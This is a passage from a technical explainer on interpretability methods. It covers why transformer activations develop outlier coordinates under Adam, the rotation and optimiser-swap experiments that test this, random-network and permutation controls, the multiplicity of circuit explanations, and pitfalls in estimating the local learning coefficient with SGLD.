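where x̄ is the average over the coordinates. The fourth power makes K sensitive to a few extreme values. The expected value without a privileged basis follows from a standard way of choosing a random direction, which is to draw each coordinate from a Gaussian (normal) distribution and rescale the result. If every feature points in a random direction, the activation vector is a sum of such vectors. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. A single coordinate 20 times the typical size, among 1,280, raises the figure to about 74.

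In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations. A value above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features' activations could be Gaussian.

The benchmark of 3 also fails in very small networks. The average kurtosis of d Gaussian coordinates is 3(d − 1)/(d + 1), which is 2.85 for d = 40 but only 2 for d = 5. With five coordinates, the kurtosis cannot exceed 3.25, however extreme the outlier. An experimenter with a toy network should therefore compare the measured kurtosis with the kurtosis after each of many random rotations of the same activations.

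### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

The symmetry argument has a gap, because transformers also contain layer normalisation (LayerNorm). It subtracts the average over the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah replaced it with a version that divides by the root mean square and has a single learned scale α:

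xᵢ → α xᵢ / √(mean of xⱼ²)

A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so this operation treats all directions alike. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its outliers were if anything more extreme, so LayerNorm was not necessary for them.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a network might keep large and small features in separate coordinates because adding them together loses precision. To test this, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated the modified model's trained weights at random. In exact arithmetic the rotation would not change the model's output, so any effect had to come from floating-point rounding. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than the difference between two training seeds, so the trained network gained almost nothing from keeping its large values in single coordinates.

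*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) later used the same freedom to rotate language models and spread out the outliers before converting the models to 4-bit numbers, which cannot represent very large and very small values together.

Rotating a finished network does not show whether rounding in the gradients created the outliers during training. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same rotation, so the layers shared one set of coordinates and the stream used another. In the other, each read and write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original.

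| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the layers' coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | The same coordinates |
| One shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as without rotation |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

The equal losses are moderate evidence against the rounding hypothesis. If aligned coordinates protected precision, forcing the layers to work in unrelated coordinates should have raised the loss. The shared rotation is stronger evidence, because the outliers followed the layers' weights. Outliers that protected small features should have appeared in the residual stream, where the network adds features of different sizes together. The independent rotations also show that a single layer produces only a small effect, and that large outliers need many layers to share coordinates.

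Adam was the strongest remaining candidate for the cause of the outliers, since it divides each weight's gradient by a running average kept separately for that weight. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reached this explanation by elimination. They did not show that the outliers vanish under another optimiser, and they allowed that an unidentified mechanism could be responsible. *Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on image anomalies, names the initial weights as another possible source of coordinate dependence. Weights drawn uniformly from an interval fill a cube, so rotating them changes their distribution, whereas rotating Gaussian weights does not. Ordinary weight decay can be ruled out because it depends only on the sum of the squared weights, which rotation leaves unchanged.

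### Two parameters and one rotation

A loss with two weights shows how Adam can favour particular coordinates. The loss L = ½(x² + y²) is a round bowl with its minimum at the origin, and its gradient at (3, 4) is also (3, 4). From that point, with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves straight towards the minimum, to (2.7, 3.6). Adam's first step is the same size in every coordinate whatever the gradient, so it moves to (2.9, 3.9).

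Now describe the same plane with axes turned by 45°:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2

The bowl is still ½(u² + v²), and the starting point becomes (4.95, 0.71). Gradient descent moves to (4.45, 0.64), which is (2.7, 3.6) in the original coordinates. Every later step also matches the original run, so the whole path is unchanged. Adam again subtracts 0.1 from each coordinate and moves to (4.85, 0.61), which is (3.00, 3.86) in the original coordinates.

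| | Original axes | Rotated axes, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2.7, 3.6) | (2.7, 3.6) |
| Adam | (2.9, 3.9) | (3.0, 3.86) |

Adam moved diagonally in the first case and parallel to the y-axis in the second, although a round bowl has no preferred direction. The directions differ because squaring each entry of a gradient and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that Adam is unaffected by changes that only reorder coordinates or flip their signs. A test that only shuffles neurons would therefore miss the effect.

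The example shows that Adam can favour certain coordinates, but not why it would produce outliers in them. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation. Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per coordinate. The entries of XXᵀ measure the overlap between inputs, and those of XᵀX measure the overlap between coordinates. The squared entries add up to the same total in both matrices, and this total is large if many inputs have similar activations. In XᵀX, it can be large because many coordinates vary together or because a few are very big. For instance, a network could represent every input as (1, 1) or as (√2, 0). The overlaps between inputs are the same in both cases, but only (√2, 0) has an outlier.

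*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam pushes networks towards the second choice because it handles each coordinate separately. The identity allows either choice, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not fully rigorous.

### Replacing Adam with gradient descent

In 2024 Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested Adam's role directly. They trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple computer-generated children's stories, which took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. They measured excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), which is expected to be 0 without a privileged basis. Under Adam it rose above 100. When they trained the same model using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, it stayed near 0 throughout. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same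 loss.

Comparing the models at equal loss matters, since a network that has learned less might also have fewer outliers. The number of steps doesn't explain the result either, because the model without outliers trained for longer. Caples and Neuhaus concluded that Adam was the primary cause. The experiment supports that for their model, but the two optimisers differ in learning rate and step size as well as in how they treat coordinates, and He and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate or a larger epsilon reduces outliers even under Adam.

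Networks trained with different optimisers can also reach the same loss by different paths. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) tracked the weights of a 51-million-parameter transformer trained mainly on TinyStories. Under AdamW, one direction accounted for about 80% of the squared movement away from the initial weights, with structured movement in other directions. Under SGD, the path was almost a straight line, even at matched validation loss. Swapping the optimiser can therefore show that a network can reach a given loss without the pattern, but it can't show which property of Adam produced the pattern.

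### Running Adam in rotated coordinates

A narrower test keeps Adam and changes only its coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's formula and rotates the step back. The paper compares it with other optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Except where stated, the models in the table had a single normalisation scale and a modified softmax that lets an attention head ignore every token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Kurtosis is the ordinary kind, which is 3 for a normal distribution.

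| Training | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, eight times as long | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, eight times as long | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam, separate scale for each coordinate | 26.7 | 381 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323 |

OrthoAdam nearly matched Adam's perplexity in the same number of steps, and the outliers disappeared. This is better evidence that the choice of coordinates matters than the SGD result is, because OrthoAdam differs little from Adam in speed or in its use of adaptive step sizes.

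Outliers return in the last two rows. This is understandable with separate scales, which make the architecture itself depend on the coordinates. It is harder to explain with ordinary softmax, since nothing obvious in that model favours any coordinate. In a longer run with the same combination, the kurtosis was 446 at the first token and about 20 elsewhere. Attention heads tend to default to the first token when there is nothing useful to attend to, which may explain why its activations are large, but not why they are concentrated in single coordinates.

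Rotating Adam's coordinates can also make training worse. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained a 124-million-parameter transformer less well when a random rotation mixed all of its weights. Rotations within one layer did less harm. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports a similar drop in performance in a GPT-2 model of about the same size. An experimenter should therefore check that the rotated run reached a loss comparable to the unrotated run's before drawing conclusions from a missing pattern.

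He and colleagues obtained fewer outliers with SOAP, an optimiser that trains faster than Adam. SOAP rotates the weights into coordinates computed from past gradients and applies AdamW there. Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's size over the inputs, and equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large. In a 125-million-parameter model, switching from AdamW to SOAP lowered the perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8 and the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. But keeping AdamW and removing the normalisation layers, with other adjustments to keep training stable, also lowered the kurtosis, to 12.0. He and colleagues therefore attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between the optimiser and normalisation.

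### When a swap leaves outliers behind

Work on larger models supports that view. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with Muon. This optimiser processes the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update equally strong in all of the gradient's principal directions, so it has no preferred coordinates. Their standard Muon set-up still used Adam to train the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors.

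| Model, trained on 100 billion tokens | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | 361 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, single normalisation scale | 67 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, extra matrices next to them | 703 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, both changes | 0.04 |

In the second row, Adam was still training part of the network and the normalisation had a separate scale for each coordinate, so that row alone isn't enough to conclude that the optimiser hardly mattered. The extra matrices can spread outliers from the embeddings over many coordinates. No run combined Muon throughout with a single normalisation scale, so we can't tell from the table how much of the remaining 361 came from normalisation. With both changes, the model stayed free of outliers over a trillion tokens.

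Swapping optimisers late in training is even less informative. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four tasks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. The results were probably mixed because an optimiser without preferred coordinates has no particular tendency to remove an existing alignment. The new optimiser should therefore start from the original random weights.

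### A rotation test for toy networks

The test applies only where the architecture has rotational symmetry, as in the hidden layer of the ReLU autoencoder. It does not apply to the absolute-value network, because its hidden ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so creates a privileged basis under any optimiser.

Singh describes a test that works even if no outlier appears. Pairs of networks are trained on the same data in the same order. In the main pair, the networks start with identical outputs, but one has its internal weights rotated. A second pair starts with identical weights, to check the code. The networks in a third pair differ by random changes of about 10⁻⁷, to show how much tiny errors grow during training, and those in a fourth start from unrelated weights. If the rotated pair drifts apart much more than the pair with tiny changes, the optimiser depends on the coordinates.

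The test network was a two-layer transformer trained on addition mod 47. Singh rotated the query and key weights of each attention head together, which leaves the attention scores unchanged. After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins differed by about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair with tiny changes. By the end of training, the product of the twins' query and key matrices differed by 56%, so Adam had not simply found rotated versions of the same solution. Under SGD, the rotated twins stayed as close as rounding allowed. Under Muon, they drifted apart later, but so did the control pair, so a researcher without that control would have wrongly attributed the drift to the rotation.

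Singh also replaced Adam's separate running averages of the squared gradient with one average for the whole network. This scalar-Adam keeps momentum and an adaptive step size but has no preferred coordinates. On a task of recovering a hidden matrix from incomplete measurements, its error was 0.201 and Adam's was 0.570. An intermediate version, with one average for each row of a weight matrix, also had no preferred coordinates but could take different step sizes for different rows. Its error was 0.461, so removing the dependence on coordinates closed only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. The rest came from giving some parts of the matrix larger relative steps than others. Switching from Adam to SGD changes both the dependence on coordinates and the relative step sizes.

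A useful control for the ReLU autoencoder, based on the intermediate version, is to have all the weights in column Wᵢ share one running average. Each feature then keeps its own step size, roughly as under Adam, but the choice of hidden coordinates can no longer affect the direction in which the feature moves. If feature arrows line up with the axes under ordinary Adam but not under this version, Adam's treatment of coordinates caused the alignment.

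### What an outlier coordinate means

Outlier coordinates are present in the weights and affect every calculation the network makes. Tracing them to Adam explains how they arose but does not show what they do.

*S2D* (2026) argues that large activations have meaningful directions but that their extreme size is mostly an optimisation artefact. Its evidence includes the contrast between Adam and SGD and the finding that rotating the training coordinates removes outliers without harming performance. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) examines a related kind of extreme value, which appears at a few tokens. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activations from 3,818 to 12,275 but raised perplexity only from 10.1 to 10.4, which suggests that an activation's size is a poor guide to its importance.

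Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, reach the opposite conclusion about whether outliers are useful. They propose that outliers let a network control the size of the other coordinates. If a layer normalises (1, 1, 1, 1) by its root mean square, each entry stays at 1. If the first entry is 10 instead, the root mean square is 5.1 and the other three shrink to about 0.2. The network can then suppress the first entry with a small learned scale. In the models they studied, the scales for outlier coordinates were far below average, in one case 0.006 where the mean was 1.

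In models with 2 billion parameters, capping activations at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. This shows that the networks relied on large values, but not that large values were necessary. When Qiu and colleagues gave a model that already had gated attention an explicit way to rescale its activations, the change reduced the largest values from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006.

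The two positions can be reconciled, because a network may benefit from a large value somewhere while the optimiser influences whether that value sits in one coordinate or is spread over many. Having a separate normalisation scale for each coordinate also gives the network a reason to use a single coordinate, since it can scale that coordinate down without affecting the others. This can't explain the outliers that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found when all coordinates shared one scale.

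Kurtosis doesn't show what an outlier does. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis and Ashkboos, 2025) compared models trained with six optimisers and found that kurtosis failed to predict which would lose the most performance when converted to low precision. Kurtosis also misses special directions that don't line up with coordinates. Guda (2026) described such a structure, organised around the output-layer direction for the token a model is about to predict. Scrambling the directions of greatest variation, apart from that one, changed the generated text after about one token on average, compared with about 23 tokens for a random set of directions. Some of this difference is expected, because scrambling directions with more variation disturbs the network more. But this structure would rotate with the network, so Adam's bias towards coordinate directions can't explain it by itself.

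In a toy network, the experimenter can intervene on the trained weights to separate what caused a pattern from what the pattern does. Rotating the hidden layer shows whether the trained network depends on the alignment, and removing the large component shows whether it depends on the component itself. If the loss stays about the same after the rotation but rises after the removal, the network uses the component, and the component's alignment with a single coordinate reflects training more than the task.

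## Testing the analysis method on random networks and known answers

A pattern can pass checks on the code, arithmetic and training and still be an artefact of the analysis method. Researchers test a method on controls, which are networks or datasets where they already know the right answer. A negative control, such as an untrained network or a dataset with shuffled labels, lacks the structure the method is meant to find, so any detection is a false alarm. In a positive control, researchers build the structure in, for example by setting the weights by hand or compiling a known program into the network. If the method misses it there, it can't be trusted to find it elsewhere.

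### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and collects cases in which popular methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

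Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to the output, can still look sensible after the network's weights are randomised. Probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, have reached high accuracy on randomised networks. Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable features when they trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers. Even with causal methods, Sutter and colleagues could match random networks to algorithms that the networks had never learned.

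The paper also includes a small demonstration with BERT, a language model, using random weights. On 300 film reviews, several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted this better than chance. According to the paper, a correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "terrible" and which with "wonderful".

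The paper proposes comparing a trained network with randomised networks of the same architecture instead of with random guessing. It does this for three probing tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each task.

| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review, from BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
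| Part of speech, from BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Location of a named place, from Pythia-160m | Every layer is better | The final layers are clearly better |

In the third task, only the layers after the embeddings were random. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and 38% could still be recovered after the random layers. Someone comparing the result only with guessing would have credited all of this to the later layers. The sentiment result doesn't prove that training BERT added nothing, because the trained network's advantage grew in later layers and the test used only 1,000 reviews.

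### A permutation test for a toy network

The same test works for modular addition. In a network trained on addition mod 113, each coordinate of the embedding is a list of 113 weights, one for each number. If the weights are periodic, most of their Fourier power lies in a few of the 56 possible frequencies, so a natural score is the share of power in the strongest five. An even spread would score 5/56, or about 0.09, so a researcher who measured 0.36 might report periodic structure.

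But untrained weights don't score 0.09. The score selects the five strongest frequencies after seeing the data, and random weights always have some strong frequencies by luck. For independent, normally distributed weights, the strongest frequency alone has an expected share of

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/56) / 56 = 0.082

and the strongest five together average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A score of 0.36 is therefore unremarkable.

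Suppose the researcher also scores B = 19 untrained networks, and one of them reaches 0.37 while the rest stay below 0.36. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1) = 2/20 = 0.10

If training had no effect on the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks when grouped with the 20 untrained networks. The added 1 counts the trained network itself, so the p-value cannot be zero. With B untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

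With several trained networks, the researcher can shuffle the labels "trained" and "untrained". Suppose three trained networks score 0.46, 0.38 and 0.32, and six untrained ones score 0.34, 0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.26. There are 84 ways to pick three of the nine scores. The trained scores add up to 1.16, and only one other choice has a total at least as high (0.46, 0.38 and 0.34, which add up to 1.18). The p-value is therefore 2/84, or 0.024.

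Every untrained network has to go through the same analysis as the trained one, including any selection. If the researcher chose the most periodic of 128 coordinates in the trained network, the comparison must use the most periodic of 128 in each untrained network. That coordinate will typically score about 0.4.

Papers often also report a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a result and the average control score. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) points out that a z-score is meaningless when the control scores vary by less than the precision of the calculation. One of the paper's similarity measures had a standard deviation of 0.000041 across control runs, less than one unit in the last reported digit, so the paper gives no z-score for it.

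### What to randomise

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one cannot reveal which patterns are artefacts of training. The untrained network has not been updated by Adam or accumulated rounding errors, so a trained network with outlier coordinates would easily score higher even if the optimiser had produced the outliers. A stricter control is a network trained in exactly the same way on shuffled labels. In addition mod 113, shuffling the 12,769 answers leaves a table that the network can memorise but no rule to learn. If this network scores as high as the one trained on the correct answers, the pattern does not depend on learning addition.

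*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physical equations, combines both ideas. For most equations, its controls were five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations, and a finding counted only if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the controls' scores. Shuffling a quantity's values across positions was useless as a control because it destroyed the smoothness that nearly all physical quantities share, so every quantity passed with a z-score above 5.

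Shuffling can also be the strict choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) shuffled the labels and then repeated the whole fitting procedure, which showed how large an effect the procedure could produce without real labels. This test was harder to pass than a comparison with random directions that had the same covariance as the activations. The two papers differ in what their shuffling preserved. When the right control is unclear, a researcher can use several, as in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026). In its strictest check, a result had to exceed the highest of the 95th percentiles from all the controls.

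A pattern that appears both before and after training may still be real, so these comparisons can lead researchers to reject it wrongly. An untrained network's architecture may favour smooth functions, and its random layers pass on much of the structure in the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that layers of BERT that failed the part-of-speech test still contain information about parts of speech, and that the comparison measures only how much training added. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) likewise uses random-weight models as a matched reference for the contribution of training.

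A researcher who claims that a network learned a pattern needs to show that the pattern scores higher in the trained network than in an untrained one. This comparison isn't needed to claim only that the pattern is present. Evidence that a pattern is present or learned does not show that the network uses it. To test for use, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends interventions like Nanda and colleagues' removal of the key frequencies. A trained network may well rely on structure that its random initial weights already contained, and removing that structure would then damage performance even though it scored no higher than in the controls.

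### Many circuits in one small network

Some methods fail by accepting too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list the possible explanations and count how many met the field's usual standards. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

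They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", for example, or as "a without b, or b without a". For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. When they replaced those neurons' values with values from another input, the output had to change as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

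As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search skipped the denser circuits.

The counts do overstate the variety, because a perfect circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. XOR also has only four input combinations, which rule out few explanations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained on a richer task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not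 narrow the choice to one either.

A circuit that passes these tests is therefore sufficient for the behaviour on the tested inputs. It may not be the only sufficient circuit, and the intact network may not depend on it. An automatic search may return a single circuit only because of how it chooses among candidates.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how this happens. Two neurons, A and B, both copy the input X, and the output is "A or B". The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output, and choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. If the experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 but circuit {B} predicts 0, which rules out {B}. The corresponding test on B rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}. In larger networks nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and the 159 algorithm matches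 had already passed intervention tests of this general kind.

One response is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided that researchers state what the explanation is for. Another response is to look for what stays the same. Hu and colleagues note that an algorithm can persist across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change, so a claim about the algorithm may hold even when a claim about particular neurons does not.

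### Networks built from known programs

A positive control works only if the supposed answer is right, and for the compressed computation model it was wrong. Building the network from a program avoids this problem.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used networks built from known programs to check a method that tests whether two networks solve a task in the same way. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be translated into transformers. Four solutions sort the list first, and two detect duplicates by counting. From each solution, they generated 100 networks with different weights and architectures but the same underlying program.

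Sun and Toneva's method compares networks' internal representations and gives a score near 1 when it cannot distinguish two networks. They first tested it on networks derived from hand-written programs. Networks with the same program scored high, while the average was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The scores therefore reflect how closely the programs are related. Sun and Toneva applied the method to ordinary language models only after these tests. Networks derived from hand-written programs may be tidier than trained ones, so success on them is a minimum requirement.

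### Sampling estimates that have not converged

Some measurements come from a long random calculation that can go wrong in its own right. An example is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate a solution is, meaning how freely the weights can change without raising the loss much. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume V of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance δ of the minimum. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, the volume shrinks as

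V(δ) ∝ δ^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πδ, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is only 1/4, because there is much more room near the minimum. With d weights λ is at most d/2, the value for an ordinary bowl.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network of any size. Lau and colleagues instead start at the trained weights w* and take a long random walk called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient, adds random noise and pulls the weights slightly back towards w*. The estimate is

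λ̂ = nβ (average loss on the walk − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/log n.

A single weight with loss ½aw² shows how the settings bias the estimate. The correct answer is 1/2. Leaving out the pull towards w* and computing gradients on the full dataset, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − c and adds noise, where c is the step size times nβa/2. On a long walk the estimate averages

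½ / (1 − c/2)

so a large step inflates it. A short walk has the opposite effect, because the weight starts at the minimum and needs time to spread out.

| c | Steps | Average estimate (correct value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 5,000, first half discarded | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 1.9 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Above 2 | Any large number | Grows without limit |

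A network's curvature differs greatly between directions, but a walk usually uses one step size for all of them. The most curved direction limits the step size, and the flattest determines how many steps the walk needs. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight walks of 4,000 steps on small transformers and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each.

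Lau and colleagues recommend plotting the loss along the walk and using only the part where it is flat. Even a slow upward slope can mean that the estimate is far too low. "Not a number" values suggest that the step is too large. A negative estimate means that the walk found a lower loss than it started with, either because w* was not close to a minimum or because the walk escaped to a better solution. A stronger pull towards w* can prevent the escape, but too strong a pull hides the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues also borrow an acceptance probability from a related sampling method and recommend keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. They advise a larger step when the average falls below that range, but this appears to be a slip, since larger steps cause the numerical errors that lower the average.

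Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five sampling methods on deep linear networks, for which theory gives the exact local learning coefficient (LLC). Existing proofs that stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) converges rely on assumptions that fail in these networks. Every method was accurate at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where the method was right on average. In a small language model, SGLD could also give plausible but wrong values without any obvious warning. A version that rescales each weight's step, as the optimiser RMSProp does, worked over a wider range of step sizes and failed visibly when the step was too large.

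Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at less degenerate solutions but too low at more degenerate ones, so a difference between two estimates may partly reflect a change in bias. A constant step size probably leaves some bias however long the walk is, according to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). However, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that SGLD agreed with a slower method that corrects its step errors.

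The six-feature ReLU autoencoder provides another known answer, an LLC of 8.5 for both the pentagon with a constant output and the hexagon. After discarding every walk that spent more than 5% of its steps below the starting loss, Chen and colleagues still obtained estimates of 9.9 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.6 across walks. An LLC cannot exceed half the number of parameters, which is 9 for this 18-parameter network.

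Researchers often track the local learning coefficient (LLC) during training, when the weights may not be near a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that on a straight slope with gradient g, the usual estimate is −t²h²‖g‖², where t = nβ and h is the width of the region the walk explores. The estimate then reflects the slope and the chosen width, so a sudden change in it need not mean that the solution has become more or less degenerate.

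Using the variance of the loss along the walk avoids the need for a reference loss at w*, but random batches add their own variance. Cai estimated this variance by evaluating the same weights on several batches, then subtracted it. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, the uncorrected measure fell between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the data). The corrected measure fell and then rose again in all five. At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value, enough to hide the turning point.
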